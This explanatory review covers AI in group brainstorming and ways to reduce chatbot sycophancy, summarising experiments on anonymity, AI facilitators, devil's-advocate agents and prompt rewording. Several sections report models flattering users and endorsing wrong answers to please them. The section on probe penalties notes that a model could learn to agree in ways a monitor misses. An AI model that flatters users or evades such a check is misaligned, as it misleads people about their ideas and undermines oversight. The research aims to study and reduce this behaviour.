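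Some people say anonymity helps them. In the experiment with 96 students and an AI group member, La Scala and colleagues asked whether the anonymous board, which every group used, had influenced the group's work. Of the 63 answers that gave a reason, 20 mentioned lower social barriers, such as less fear of "saying something silly". One student would have preferred to defend an idea in front of classmates, which is hard to do anonymously. The experiment had no groups with named ideas for comparison.

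Rewriting also can't hide what a person knows. If an anonymous note says the last bus leaves at half past four, staff may guess it came from the colleague who takes the bus.

Anonymity can also encourage free riding, which Diehl and Stroebe found when people did not expect to be assessed individually. One compromise is to judge ideas without names and then reveal only who proposed the best ones. People can then get credit for strong ideas and have little to fear from offering weak ones.

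In *The impact of mixed-anonymity on brainstorming performance*, Wöllner, Schweisfurth and Brem (2026) tested this compromise in two field experiments without AI. In the first, 216 students worked alone on ideas for new products or services. The researchers told one group that their names would stay hidden, another that their names would appear with their ideas, and a third that they would be named only if their ideas ranked in the top three. The number, novelty and value of the ideas did not differ significantly between the groups.

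In the second experiment, 192 people worked under all three rules. Their ideas were more novel under the compromise than under either alternative, but no more numerous or valuable. Neither evaluation apprehension nor free riding explained the difference.

The first experiment could have missed a small effect, since the researchers chose its sample size to detect a medium one. In the second, people could compare the rules, which may have made the compromise seem more interesting than it would on its own. The researchers say the data for the first experiment predate the widespread availability of generative AI, but recruitment continued until February 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release, so some students may have had help from it. Because participants worked alone, the experiments reveal little about the fear of speaking in front of a deputy head.

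### Writing first and talking later

Brainwriting targets production blocking by having everyone write at the same time. In *AI-Augmented Brainwriting* (Shaer, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), the process has three steps:

1. Each member picks a colour and writes at least three ideas on a shared online board in three minutes. The group repeats this until everyone has written at least six.
2. Members read and discuss all the ideas, then prompt GPT-3 together for new ones that build on them.
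3. They choose the best ideas through discussion and develop them with the model's help.

People write down their own ideas before the model joins in, so its suggestions can't cause fixation in the first step. Sixteen students on a design course tried this process, and Shaer and colleagues concluded that adding a model could improve both the process and its results. A trial this small is more useful for demonstrating the process than for measuring how much the model helps.

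This version of brainwriting does much less to reduce bias from status or prejudice, because the colours show who wrote each note and the group chooses ideas by open discussion. If the deputy head's notes are green, everyone knows which ideas are the deputy head's.

Sharing ideas in rounds may also reduce how many ideas people produce. In the 96-student experiment, groups without AI produced about 0.79 standard deviations fewer ideas per person in rounds than when they saw new ideas immediately. However, students working in rounds built on one another's ideas more, with an average of 0.43 direct follow-ups per idea, compared with 0.13 in live sessions. The separate rooms and facilitators may again explain part of the difference.

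*Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding anonymity to this sequence. Members first develop ideas privately with a model, then submit them to a shared pool. The model removes clues to authorship, gives every idea the same format and groups near-duplicates. Discussion begins only when the pool is ready. While the group is exploring, the model encourages people to build on the ideas. Later, it looks for assumptions and possible failures.

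De Freitas and colleagues cite evidence that working alone before meeting can produce better results than brainstorming as a group throughout, but they don't test the combination of steps they recommend.

They acknowledge that in the private stage, the model will probably tend to agree with its user. The pool of plans might stay varied because members have different leanings, but some would rest on assumptions nobody had questioned.

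They also warn that status can regain its influence when the group chooses among the ideas. An anonymous pool hides who wrote each idea, but not who is speaking about it. If the deputy head calls the seventh idea the obvious winner, a colleague who is afraid to disagree is no better off than in an ordinary meeting.

A secret vote before the discussion would reduce this pressure, but if the warning about the bus is not in the pool, people would vote before hearing it. Discussing the ideas first would bring out more information but also give the deputy head a chance to influence the vote.

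### An AI that disagrees

When most of a group agrees, a junior member may keep an objection private to avoid trouble. A colleague who plays devil's advocate takes a similar risk, but an AI can object without risking anyone's career. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), 96 people in South Korea worked in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups chose a team leader and a contractor, so the study tested decision-making rather than ideation. Instructions steered the seniors toward a safe option and the junior toward a bolder one, and the junior believed the seniors controlled part of the junior's pay.

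Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, GPT-4o posted a question or gentle counterargument to the majority view every eight turns. In the other half, the junior could also send GPT-4o private objections, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this feature, so they couldn't tell when an objection came from the junior.

| Juniors' average results | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments plus relayed messages |
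|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (1 to 7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised (1 to 7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience (1 to 7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The researchers had expected the relay to make juniors feel safer, but it made them feel less safe. Interviews suggest that this was because seniors paid little attention to the AI. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A junior loses nothing when seniors ignore a counterargument that the AI thought of, but if the objection is the junior's own, the junior sees it fail and can't defend it without giving up anonymity. Juniors also had to wait for the AI's next turn, and one complained that the AI had made an idea sound too formal.

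Counterarguments without the relay worked better for the juniors. They felt less marginalised and were more satisfied with the outcome, though they felt no safer than without AI. Across the experiment, about 80% of decisions still followed the seniors' preferences, so the benefit was mostly in how juniors experienced the discussion.

Lee and colleagues conclude that relaying messages increased juniors' participation, but the evidence is weak. Juniors sent about as many messages as before, and the increase in the amount they typed was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Each AI condition had only 12 juniors, so a few unhappy people could have changed the averages considerably. The tasks had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether more dissent would have improved the decisions.

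*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), an earlier paper on an AI devil's advocate, describes similar reactions. One junior felt less alone in disagreeing. Another thought it would take less energy to decide without the AI if the outcome was going to be the same. Lee and colleagues quote two juniors in almost the same words, so the two papers may share participants and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

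### Running the discussion

An AI facilitator can try to even out participation and get people to share what only they know, such as a new colleague's knowledge of the bus timetable. Researchers often test this with a "hidden profile" task, in which each member has information that the others lack and the group can find the best option only by combining it.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates by text chat. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the conversation and stepped in when it judged this would help. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative when people seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It was not told which candidate was best. Some of these groups had one facilitator that wrote to everyone, while in others each member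 had a private one.

Of the groups without AI, 32.6% chose the best candidate, compared with 56.5% of the groups with either kind of facilitator. Members also revealed more of their private information about the best candidate when the facilitator wrote to everyone, averaging 2.3 facts per group compared with 1.7 without AI. Groups with private facilitators averaged 1.9, not significantly more than groups without AI.

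Because the facilitator used all three techniques, the experiment can't show whether playing devil's advocate helped. The measure of success also favoured agreement, since a group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. The AI made unanimous votes more likely, so part of the improvement may have come from persuading a lone dissenter in groups where the other two members already favoured the best candidate.

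*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 281 groups of five chose a city to host a sporting event. A GPT-4o facilitator increased the amount of information people shared, mainly by getting the least active members to contribute more. But neither the AI nor a human facilitator significantly affected the final choice.

| | Córdova and colleagues | Alsobay and colleagues |
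|---|---|---|
| Members per group | 3 | 5 |
| When the AI wrote | When it judged that a message would help | Every 90 seconds and when asked |
| Main instructions to the AI | Summarise, prompt quiet members, argue for alternatives | Make sure everyone contributes, track pros and cons |
| What members' own information favoured | A different candidate for each member | The same wrong city for everyone |

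Members' starting preferences could explain much of the difference in results. People who begin by disagreeing have a reason to compare what they know. If everyone already prefers the same option, one new fact favouring another may not seem important. A staff meeting where everybody likes the coding club is closer to the second situation, in which facilitation did not help. However, neither experiment varied starting preferences, and the facilitators also differed.

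In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026), 54 people in ten workshops worked in teams to produce their own ideas about the benefits and risks of an AI product and ways to reduce the risks. Some teams had a tool based on GPT-4.1 that, when asked, gave hints, refined ideas and grouped notes.

For a chatbot companion, the teams with AI produced 48% more ideas than those without. Raters also scored these ideas higher on most measures of quality, such as plausibility, but generally not on creativity. For a system that allocates kidneys for transplant, the paper reports that teams with AI produced 22% more ideas, but its counts (138 compared with 98) imply 41%. AI improved few of the quality scores for this system.

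Each combination of product, brainstorming method and AI use had only one team, so a single talented or tired team could have produced any of these differences. Govers and colleagues also didn't measure whose ideas the teams adopted, so better ideas from a team with AI don't show that its members had more equal influence.

The workshops are more informative about when AI gets in the way. When an earlier version of the tool showed suggestions automatically, participants found them intrusive and stopped talking to read them. With the final version, participants preferred to start with their own ideas and use AI when they got stuck or were running out of time. One participant said that under time pressure, the team became "less critical of what the tool said". Participants readily accepted help with grouping notes, a task they found tedious.

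Prompting quiet members can also backfire. In *Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups*, Wang and Dow (2026) review research on AI in live conversations and warn that such prompts can put people on the spot and that visible monitoring may make them more guarded. The new colleague might find being asked to speak in front of the deputy head worse than staying quiet. A private message would avoid that problem. In Córdova and colleagues' experiment, public and private facilitators led to equally accurate decisions and participants rated the public one more usable, but no participant had a boss in the group.

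### Could rewriting and clustering erase unusual ideas?

A model that removes clues to authorship may also remove the most useful part of an idea. Suppose the new colleague writes, "Coding at lunchtime, because the last bus leaves at half past four." A model merging near-duplicates could combine this with the suggestion of an after-school coding club and leave out the detail about the bus. Wang and Dow warn that a group may come to treat an AI summary as the official account of a discussion, which would make the omission harder to notice.

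De Freitas and colleagues want the model to preserve unusual features when it prepares the pool, but they don't test whether it does. They report that language models tend to produce typical ideas, and this tendency could also affect a model's rewriting. The workshop results don't settle the question, because they compare ideas from different teams, not the same ideas before and after rewriting. With AI, teams suggested benefits of the kidney system that were less specific to it (1.90 out of 3, compared with 2.09 without AI), but they listed risks that were more specific (1.96 compared with 1.75).

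If the model rewrites every idea in the same style, evaluators can't favor an idea for its polish. Otherwise, a rough note may lose to a polished plan that a chatbot helped to write, because people can mistake fluent writing for a good idea. A shared style might also reduce an AI judge's preference for its own writing, though nobody seems to have tested that in a group.

The risk of bias grows if the AI also advises on which ideas to drop. Shaer and colleagues built a GPT-4 tool that scores ideas for relevance, innovation and insight, partly to identify ideas that don't deserve further attention. They refined the scoring definitions using words from GPT-4's explanations, so any bias in the model could have affected the definitions as well as the scores.

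De Freitas and colleagues also describe a field experiment by Lane and colleagues (2026) in which an AI recommended whether evaluators should pass or reject submissions. When the AI gave written reasons, evaluators followed its rejections more often but were no better at recognising its mistakes. The effect was strongest for borderline submissions. Recommendations without reasons led to better decisions than people made alone. Unusual ideas are likely to be borderline cases because their value is harder to judge, so a convincing explanation could be enough to get them rejected.

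Researchers could test for lost ideas by adding some unusual ones to a pool and counting how many are still recognisable after the AI rewrites and clusters them. They could also have people rate the novelty of each idea before and after rewriting, without knowing which version they are reading. Showing the original notes beside the summary would let a group catch omissions, but the original phrasing would again reveal who wrote each note. For relayed messages, Lee and colleagues suggest letting people preview and edit the AI's wording before it appears. With the same option here, the new colleague could put the bus back in before anyone else saw the list.

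## Which designs help an individual test an idea instead of having it confirmed?

Someone working alone has no colleague to point out a flaw in a plan, so either the chatbot has to point it out or the person has to look for it. Many studies show that some training method or wording makes a model agree less. Far fewer show that people then end up with better ideas, which doesn't necessarily follow. Naveed and Fain's accuracy-focused assistant resisted pressure better than the default model, but the emails people wrote with its help were not detectably better.

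### Training models to agree less

If training on human ratings makes models agreeable, further training might undo some of the effect. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) tested this on Google's PaLM models. On questions with no correct answer, larger models and models trained to follow instructions were more likely to repeat the user's opinion. When the user endorsed wrong sums, models also endorsed them, although they could otherwise identify the sums as wrong. The researchers then trained the models on artificial examples in which the right answer did not depend on the user's opinion. After this training, the models repeated users' opinions less often and stopped endorsing wrong sums when users did.

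The method worked best when the researchers first removed examples containing claims that the model couldn't assess. Training on claims outside a model's knowledge can hardly teach it to rely on that knowledge. This is a problem for developing new ideas, because a new product depends largely on claims that nobody can assess yet.

Developers can also change the reward. CHAI's *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) announces a method by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman for behaviour that training on human ratings doesn't discourage enough. (CHAI is a research centre at Berkeley.) A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Here the probe looks for signs of sycophancy, and replies that show them earn less. In outline:

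reward used in training = original reward − penalty × probe's sycophancy score

The penalty applies only to agreement that the probe detects, so a model trained with it could learn to agree in ways the probe misses.

Researchers can also adjust a model's activations without retraining it. Ye and colleagues report that this can increase or decrease agreement and praise separately, so a developer has to decide which to reduce.

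It is hard to say how much such training has achieved in commercial models. Parikh cites a document describing the April 2025 GPT-4o rollback and a training reward aimed at sycophancy. *Ask Don't Tell*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found GPT-4o notably more sycophantic than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and suggests that targeted training may be the reason. But newer models in Parikh's tests were still sycophantic in response to some phrasings. Written rules don't reliably prevent sycophancy either. OpenAI's Model Spec already told models not to dole out praise when the company released the GPT-4o update it later rolled back.

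### Changing the words of the request

Users can tell a model not to flatter them. Bhalla and Gligorić used such an instruction as a baseline: "Do not be sycophantic. Do not let the user's premise influence your final answer." *TRUTH DECAY* (2025), which tests models over several rounds of pushback, put one of two instructions before each of the user's follow-ups. The first told the model not to agree with a statement just because the user had made it, and the second told it to "be skeptical of information that comes directly from the user".

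The second instruction suits a quiz better than a plan. In a quiz, the model may well be more accurate than the user. But the teacher is the only source for what happens at the school, and if the model discounted everything the teacher said, it would disregard the thirty sign-ups along with the enthusiasm. A better instruction would tell the model to use the facts and ignore how sure the person sounds.

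AISI found that phrasing an idea as a question reduced sycophancy more than an instruction did. The researchers wrote yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, then rewrote each as statements with varying degrees of certainty. Two LLM judges scored three models' replies for sycophancy. Questions produced almost none, while statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the judges' scale. "I am convinced" drew more agreement than "I believe", which drew more than either a plain statement or "the user believes". Hobbies and relationships, the topics closest to a club or a consumer product, produced more sycophancy than the medical ones.

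The researchers then tested turning statements into questions before a model answered them. "I'm convinced a coding club would fill" would become "Would a coding club fill?" In one version, the same model rephrased the message and answered it. In the other, one model rephrased the message and passed only the question to a second model, which answered it. Both versions reduced sycophancy substantially more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and the two-model version reduced it most.

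The near-zero score for questions is unsurprising, because a model has little to agree with when the user hasn't stated a view. The rephrasing results are more useful because they suggest that removing the user's view from the prompt works better than leaving it in and telling the model to ignore it. The evidence comes from single messages that the researchers wrote, and the choice of judge affected the scores much more than the topic did.

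A question can still reveal which answer the user hopes for, as a hesitant "maybe?" did in Parikh's tests. The wording has to leave out both the claim and any hint of the hoped-for answer.

A further step is to hide whose idea it is, but calling it a friend's won't hide much if the assistant's memory includes weeks of chats about it. Jain and colleagues found that memory profiles made most of the models they tested more sycophantic, so a new chat with memory switched off is safer.

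A simpler technique is to have the model begin its reply with "wait a minute", which can reduce sycophancy, according to a daily.dev summary of a Stanford news story. The summary gives no figures.

Everything so far concerns what models write. None of these studies tested whether the people reading the answers judged their ideas any better.

### Thinking before asking

Some researchers have changed when people can use the model rather than the model itself. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 60 people about 20 minutes to think of points supporting a claim about health. Half could use GPT-4 from the start. The others could use it only after saving at least three ideas of their own.

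The people who thought first produced ideas that overlapped less with the model's (0.65 compared with 0.90 on a measure of shared words, p = 0.006). They also produced more ideas, an average of 5.6 compared with 3.9, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063). Their ideas were no more varied. The paper's abstract says starting with the model reduced the number of "original ideas", but the count included every distinct idea a person submitted, with or without the model's help.

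Some of the difference in overlap was inevitable, since people can't borrow from suggestions they haven't seen. The measure also combines an idea's overlap with every suggestion the model made, so someone who asked for more suggestions would get a higher score even if none of their ideas was closer to the model's.

The task is a bigger limitation for anyone who wants to test an idea. Participants had to support a claim, such as that urine makes a jellyfish sting worse, but didn't have to think of a reason against it. So the experiment shows that thinking first protects people from the model's influence, but not whether it protects them from their own bias. A teacher who writes down three ideas before opening the chatbot may still list only three kinds of coding club.

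A stricter version makes people commit to a judgment, such as a score or a ranking, before they see the AI's. This is a form of what decision researchers call cognitive forcing. *FlexMind* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers use such measures to keep people thinking and stop them from relying too much on AI.

Choosing an answer before hearing from the AI may not help when the AI repeats one's own view, which is a different problem from relying on the AI too much. In the self-diagnosis experiment, everyone chose a diagnosis before the AI voice spoke, but its agreement still made them more confident, and its disagreement changed many minds.

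People who type their judgment into the chat give the model something to agree with, so it is safer to write it on paper. A teacher who has written "I'll drop this if fewer than eight pupils sign up" will find it harder to decide later that five is enough. This precaution is reasonable, but nobody seems to have tested it on people choosing between their own ideas.

### Questions instead of suggestions

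*Partnering with Generative AI* has stronger evidence, because outside raters judged the finished ideas. In the first experiment, 486 people in the UK looked for new uses for car features such as cameras and sensors, and four people working in innovation at a car manufacturer rated their ideas. In the second, 640 people devised a product for university students that would cost less than £40, and 320 students rated the ideas.

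Most participants started with a short idea of their own. GPT-4.1 then asked them questions about it, suggested changes or rewrote it. Others chatted freely with the default model or had no AI. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much higher raters scored ideas developed with AI than ideas developed without it.

| What the model did | New uses for car features | Products for students |
|---|---|---|
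| Asked questions | +0.36 | +0.49 |
| Made suggestions | +0.13 (not significant) | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Rewrote the idea in one go | +0.55 | +0.50 |
| Chatted with no special instructions | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.08 (not significant) |

The first experiment doesn't quite show that questions work better than suggestions. The paper compared each only with having no AI, and a simple test of the difference between their averages gives p ≈ 0.08. The gap was much wider in the second experiment, so questions probably do work better.

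The questions may not be the cause, though. In the first experiment, the questioning chatbot also offered facts about the technology and an analogy from another field, and people considered three alternatives before choosing one to develop. One participant wanted to use car cameras for video calls. After the chatbot mentioned that the cameras work in low light and infrared, the participant developed the idea into a way of detecting threats to personal safety. That change came largely from a new fact, and unfamiliar arguments may similarly explain much of the effect in the experiment on everyday decisions.

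The questions seem to have kept people involved. The researchers read 20 conversations of each kind. When the model rewrote the idea, 90% of people accepted its version unchanged. When it made suggestions, 80% added nothing or only minor details. When it asked questions, everyone in the sample developed their idea substantially or added something new.

Rewriting raised quality as much as questions did, but it made different people's ideas more alike. This effect may be smaller than measured, because the researchers compared ideas using embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) shows that embeddings reflect wording as well as meaning. Two people's advice to eat more fruit had a similarity of 0.37, while a model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71. A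 model that rewrites everyone's ideas in its own style could therefore make them seem more alike than they are.

The student raters also said how likely they would be to buy each product. Ideas developed through questions averaged 2.51, compared with 2.34 for ideas developed without AI. Ideas that the model rewrote in one go averaged 2.24, although the researchers write in the paper's discussion that these ideas had higher purchase intent too. They treat these differences as exploratory.

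The questions were meant to develop an idea rather than test it. A chatbot can ask a teacher planning an after-school club about the timetable, equipment and supervision without ever asking whether pupils can stay until five.

### Tools that raise objections

FlexMind, the tool that Yang and colleagues built, lists three possible problems with an idea when the user selects it and clicks a button. Another click produces ways around a problem, and the user can check those for problems in turn. In the paper's example, a designer wants to clean clothes with less water by using a lemon spray. One problem is that the spray might leave dirt behind, and one proposed solution is to combine it with ultrasound.

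Twenty design and engineering professionals worked on one problem with FlexMind and another with ChatGPT and a web browser. Experts rated the FlexMind ideas 0.47 points higher on a five-point scale (uncertainty range 0.25 to 0.70), and 17 of the 20 people did better with it. On average, they looked for problems with their ideas 5.6 times with FlexMind and 0.5 times with ChatGPT. They could have asked ChatGPT what was wrong with an idea, but they rarely did. FlexMind supplied criticism, but people did not think of more problems themselves when they used it (1.5 with FlexMind and 1.65 with ChatGPT).

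We can't tell whether the criticism improved the ideas, because FlexMind also gave people more ideas to choose from, and that alone could have raised the ratings. FlexMind opens with 50 ideas in ten categories, and people saw 63 solutions on average, compared with 18 when they used ChatGPT.

Yang and colleagues also report that ideas at the end of a longer chain of problems and solutions scored higher, by 0.59 points per step in the ChatGPT sessions. With FlexMind, the tool designed to produce such chains, they estimate that the increase was 0.43 points smaller, or 0.16 points per step.

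Pairing each problem with solutions may make people more willing to consider an idea's flaws. In a separate study of six experts, one admitted to avoiding an idea's trade-offs because "I am too excited about the idea", and found them easier to face when they came with a way forward. Another hesitated over a golf cart that follows its owner, because of slow processing and unreliable tracking, but continued after reading the suggested fixes. That may have been the right decision, but a tool that offers a fix for every problem could also lead people to keep pursuing a bad idea. The researchers did not measure how often people dropped bad ideas.

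These approaches take more effort than asking a chatbot for answers:

| Approach | Effort | How people felt |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking before using AI | 11.9 minutes, compared with 9.6 when AI was available from the start | Ownership 5.0 out of 7, compared with 4.0 |
| Answering questions (car features) | Mental effort 60 out of 100, compared with 50 with the default model and 57 without AI | Ownership 5.7 out of 7, compared with 5.0 and 6.1 |
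| Examining problems in FlexMind | 20 actions, compared with 9 with ChatGPT | More enjoyable and more worth the effort than ChatGPT |

Answering questions was only slightly more demanding than working without AI. It seems hard mainly by comparison with letting the model do the work.

People didn't seem to resent the extra effort, which is surprising because users in other experiments rated accuracy-focused assistants lower. FlexMind's users may have reacted differently because they asked for the objections and could ignore them, whereas a critical chatbot judges the person. No experiment has compared the two designs.

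### Rewriting a leading request

Suppose a recent graduate wants to sell a fridge box to students and writes:

> I've designed a £35 lockable fridge box for students in shared houses. Everyone I know has had food stolen, so I'm convinced it will sell. What are its main strengths, and how should I launch it?

In this request, the graduate reveals whose idea it is and how sure they feel. They ask only for strengths and treat the launch as settled, so even an impartial model would give a one-sided answer.

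Before rewriting it, the graduate should write down, outside the chat, how likely the box is to sell 500 units in a year and what result would be a reason to drop it. The next step is to find rival ideas. Deng and colleagues describe a method for generating distinct ideas in which the model lists short titles, changes any that are too alike, and only then expands them into full ideas. This reduces fixation, because a detailed early idea would otherwise shape the later ones.

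Asking for ideas from the viewpoints of different ordinary people, such as a "Zumba-loving college student", increases the variety further. Deng and colleagues expected these viewpoints to work better than those of famous innovators like Steve Jobs, because famous innovators tend to appear together in the text that models learn from. With both techniques, the models produced more varied ideas for fitness products than people did. The ideas were not necessarily better, so the graduate still has to pick strong rivals, or ask a friend to.

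The graduate then puts the three ideas in the same style and at the same length, shuffles them, and opens a new chat with memory off:

> A small company will develop one of these products for students in shared houses. Each would sell for £35.
>
> A. A drying rack that folds flat and hangs over a door.
>
> B. A lockable box that fits on a fridge shelf.
>
> C. A stacking pan set in a different colour for each housemate.
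>
> For each product, name a group of similar products from small companies and estimate what share of them sold 500 units in their first year. Give a source, or say that you are guessing. Then name the assumption that matters most, and describe a result from a two-week test that would count against the product.
>
> Estimate each product's chance of selling 500 units in a year. Say so if the chances are too close to rank, or if an assumption looks sound.

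| Change | What it removes | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| No owner and no stated confidence | The cue to agree | Extra detail about one idea may still give the owner away |
| Rival ideas | Praise with nothing to compare it with | Weak rivals make any idea look good |
| Same style and length | Any advantage from polish or from the model's own phrasing | Rewriting may lose the detail that made an idea good |
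| Base rates | Reliance on a few vivid stories | The model may invent a figure or choose a flattering comparison group |
| Evidence against each idea | A list of strengths only | Somebody still has to run the test and accept the result |
| Permission to approve or to call a tie | Pressure to find faults or pick a winner | The model may do so anyway |

The base rate and the test should be used together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten similar products sells 500 units. The graduate shows 200 students a page about the box and invites them to pay for one in advance. Suppose also that 60% of products that succeed would get at least ten orders this way, compared with 10% of those that fail. If the box gets at least ten orders, its chance of success rises from 10% to 40%. If it gets fewer, the chance falls to about 5%.

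Now suppose the graduate asks students whether food theft annoys them. Most will say yes, whether or not they would pay £35 to prevent it. Their answers feel like support for the idea, but if 95% of successful products and 90% of failures would pass such a test, passing it raises the chance of success from 10% to only 10.5%.

The advance orders are informative because students who owe the graduate nothing decide whether to pay. The random examples in the number-rule experiment similarly helped people because nobody had picked them to fit a guess. Just knowing that chatbots flatter is a weaker safeguard, and in simulations it didn't fully protect even an ideal reasoner.

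Hiding whose idea it is also hides relevant facts about that person. The graduate may have worked for a plastics manufacturer, which would make the box easier to produce. That fact belongs in a second request, made after the first answer, asking which product the graduate is best placed to make.

Whatever the wording, the graduate can still rephrase the request until the box wins. It helps to settle on the text in advance, run it in several new chats while varying the order of the products, and count every answer. Nobody has tested this whole procedure, and most of the evidence for hiding a user's view comes from what models write, not what people then decide.

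### When criticism becomes automatic

A model that finds fault with everything is as uninformative as one that praises everything, so a user who is tired of flattery may learn nothing by telling a chatbot to be brutal. Suppose 20 of 100 ideas are good, and a harsh model rejects 95% of the good ones and 95% of the weak ones. It approves five ideas, of which one is good, the same proportion as in the original 100. People who took its advice would also drop 19 good ideas.

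Some sycophancy tests don't detect when a model wrongly condemns someone. *SyPS* (2026) measures how models respond to prompts such as "I really need you to tell me my view on this is reasonable", and to instructions against sycophancy. One of its three sets of material consists of forum posts whose writers other members had judged to be in the wrong, and the score is how often the model says they weren't. A model that condemned every writer would therefore appear to have no sycophancy. To catch this error, a test also needs posts whose writers were in the right.

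The graduate can apply the same check by adding two products to the list, one that already sells well to students and one that failed, both obscure enough that the chatbot is unlikely to recognise them. If it criticises all five products equally harshly, its criticism of the fridge box is no reason to give up on the idea.
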